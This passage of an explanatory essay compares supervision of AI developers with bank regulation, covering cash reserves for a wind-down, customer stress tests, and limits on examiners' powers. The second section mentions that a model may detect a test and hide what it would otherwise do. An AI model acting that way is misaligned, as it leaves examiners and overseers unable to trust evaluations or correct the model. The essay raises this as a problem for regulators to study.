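A cash reserve like Chatwell's could pay for a developer's wind-down. If security and essential services cost $500 million a month, $3 billion would keep them going for six months while customers switched to other suppliers and a court decided who could have the model's weights. A regulator could test the plan by asking a few large customers to run without the model for a day. If a hospital or bank could not manage that, the developer would need a longer wind-down or a backup supplier.

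### Where the comparison with banks fails

Bank regulators can study hundreds of past failures and decades of loan losses. INSEAD Knowledge points out that AI has no similar history, and that the knowledge gap between companies and regulators is wider than in finance. A model may also detect a test and hide what it would otherwise do, a problem bank examiners don't have when they review loans. An AI examiner therefore needs evidence from training and ordinary use as well as from tests.

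Governments would also have less time to respond to an AI crisis than to a banking crisis. The 30-day liquidity rule for large banks exists partly to give governments time to respond, whereas INSEAD Knowledge argues that the response to a serious AI crisis should take a day at most. A central bank can stop many runs by lending money, but no authority can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights. The most useful controls on such a model would have to work before its release.

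Bank supervisors also have more power than AI examiners would. A bank needs a licence before it can take deposits, and its regulator can close it. No federal law requires a licence to train or release an AI model, so an examiner who finds a serious danger may have to persuade the company to act, even if its rivals are about to release models of their own.
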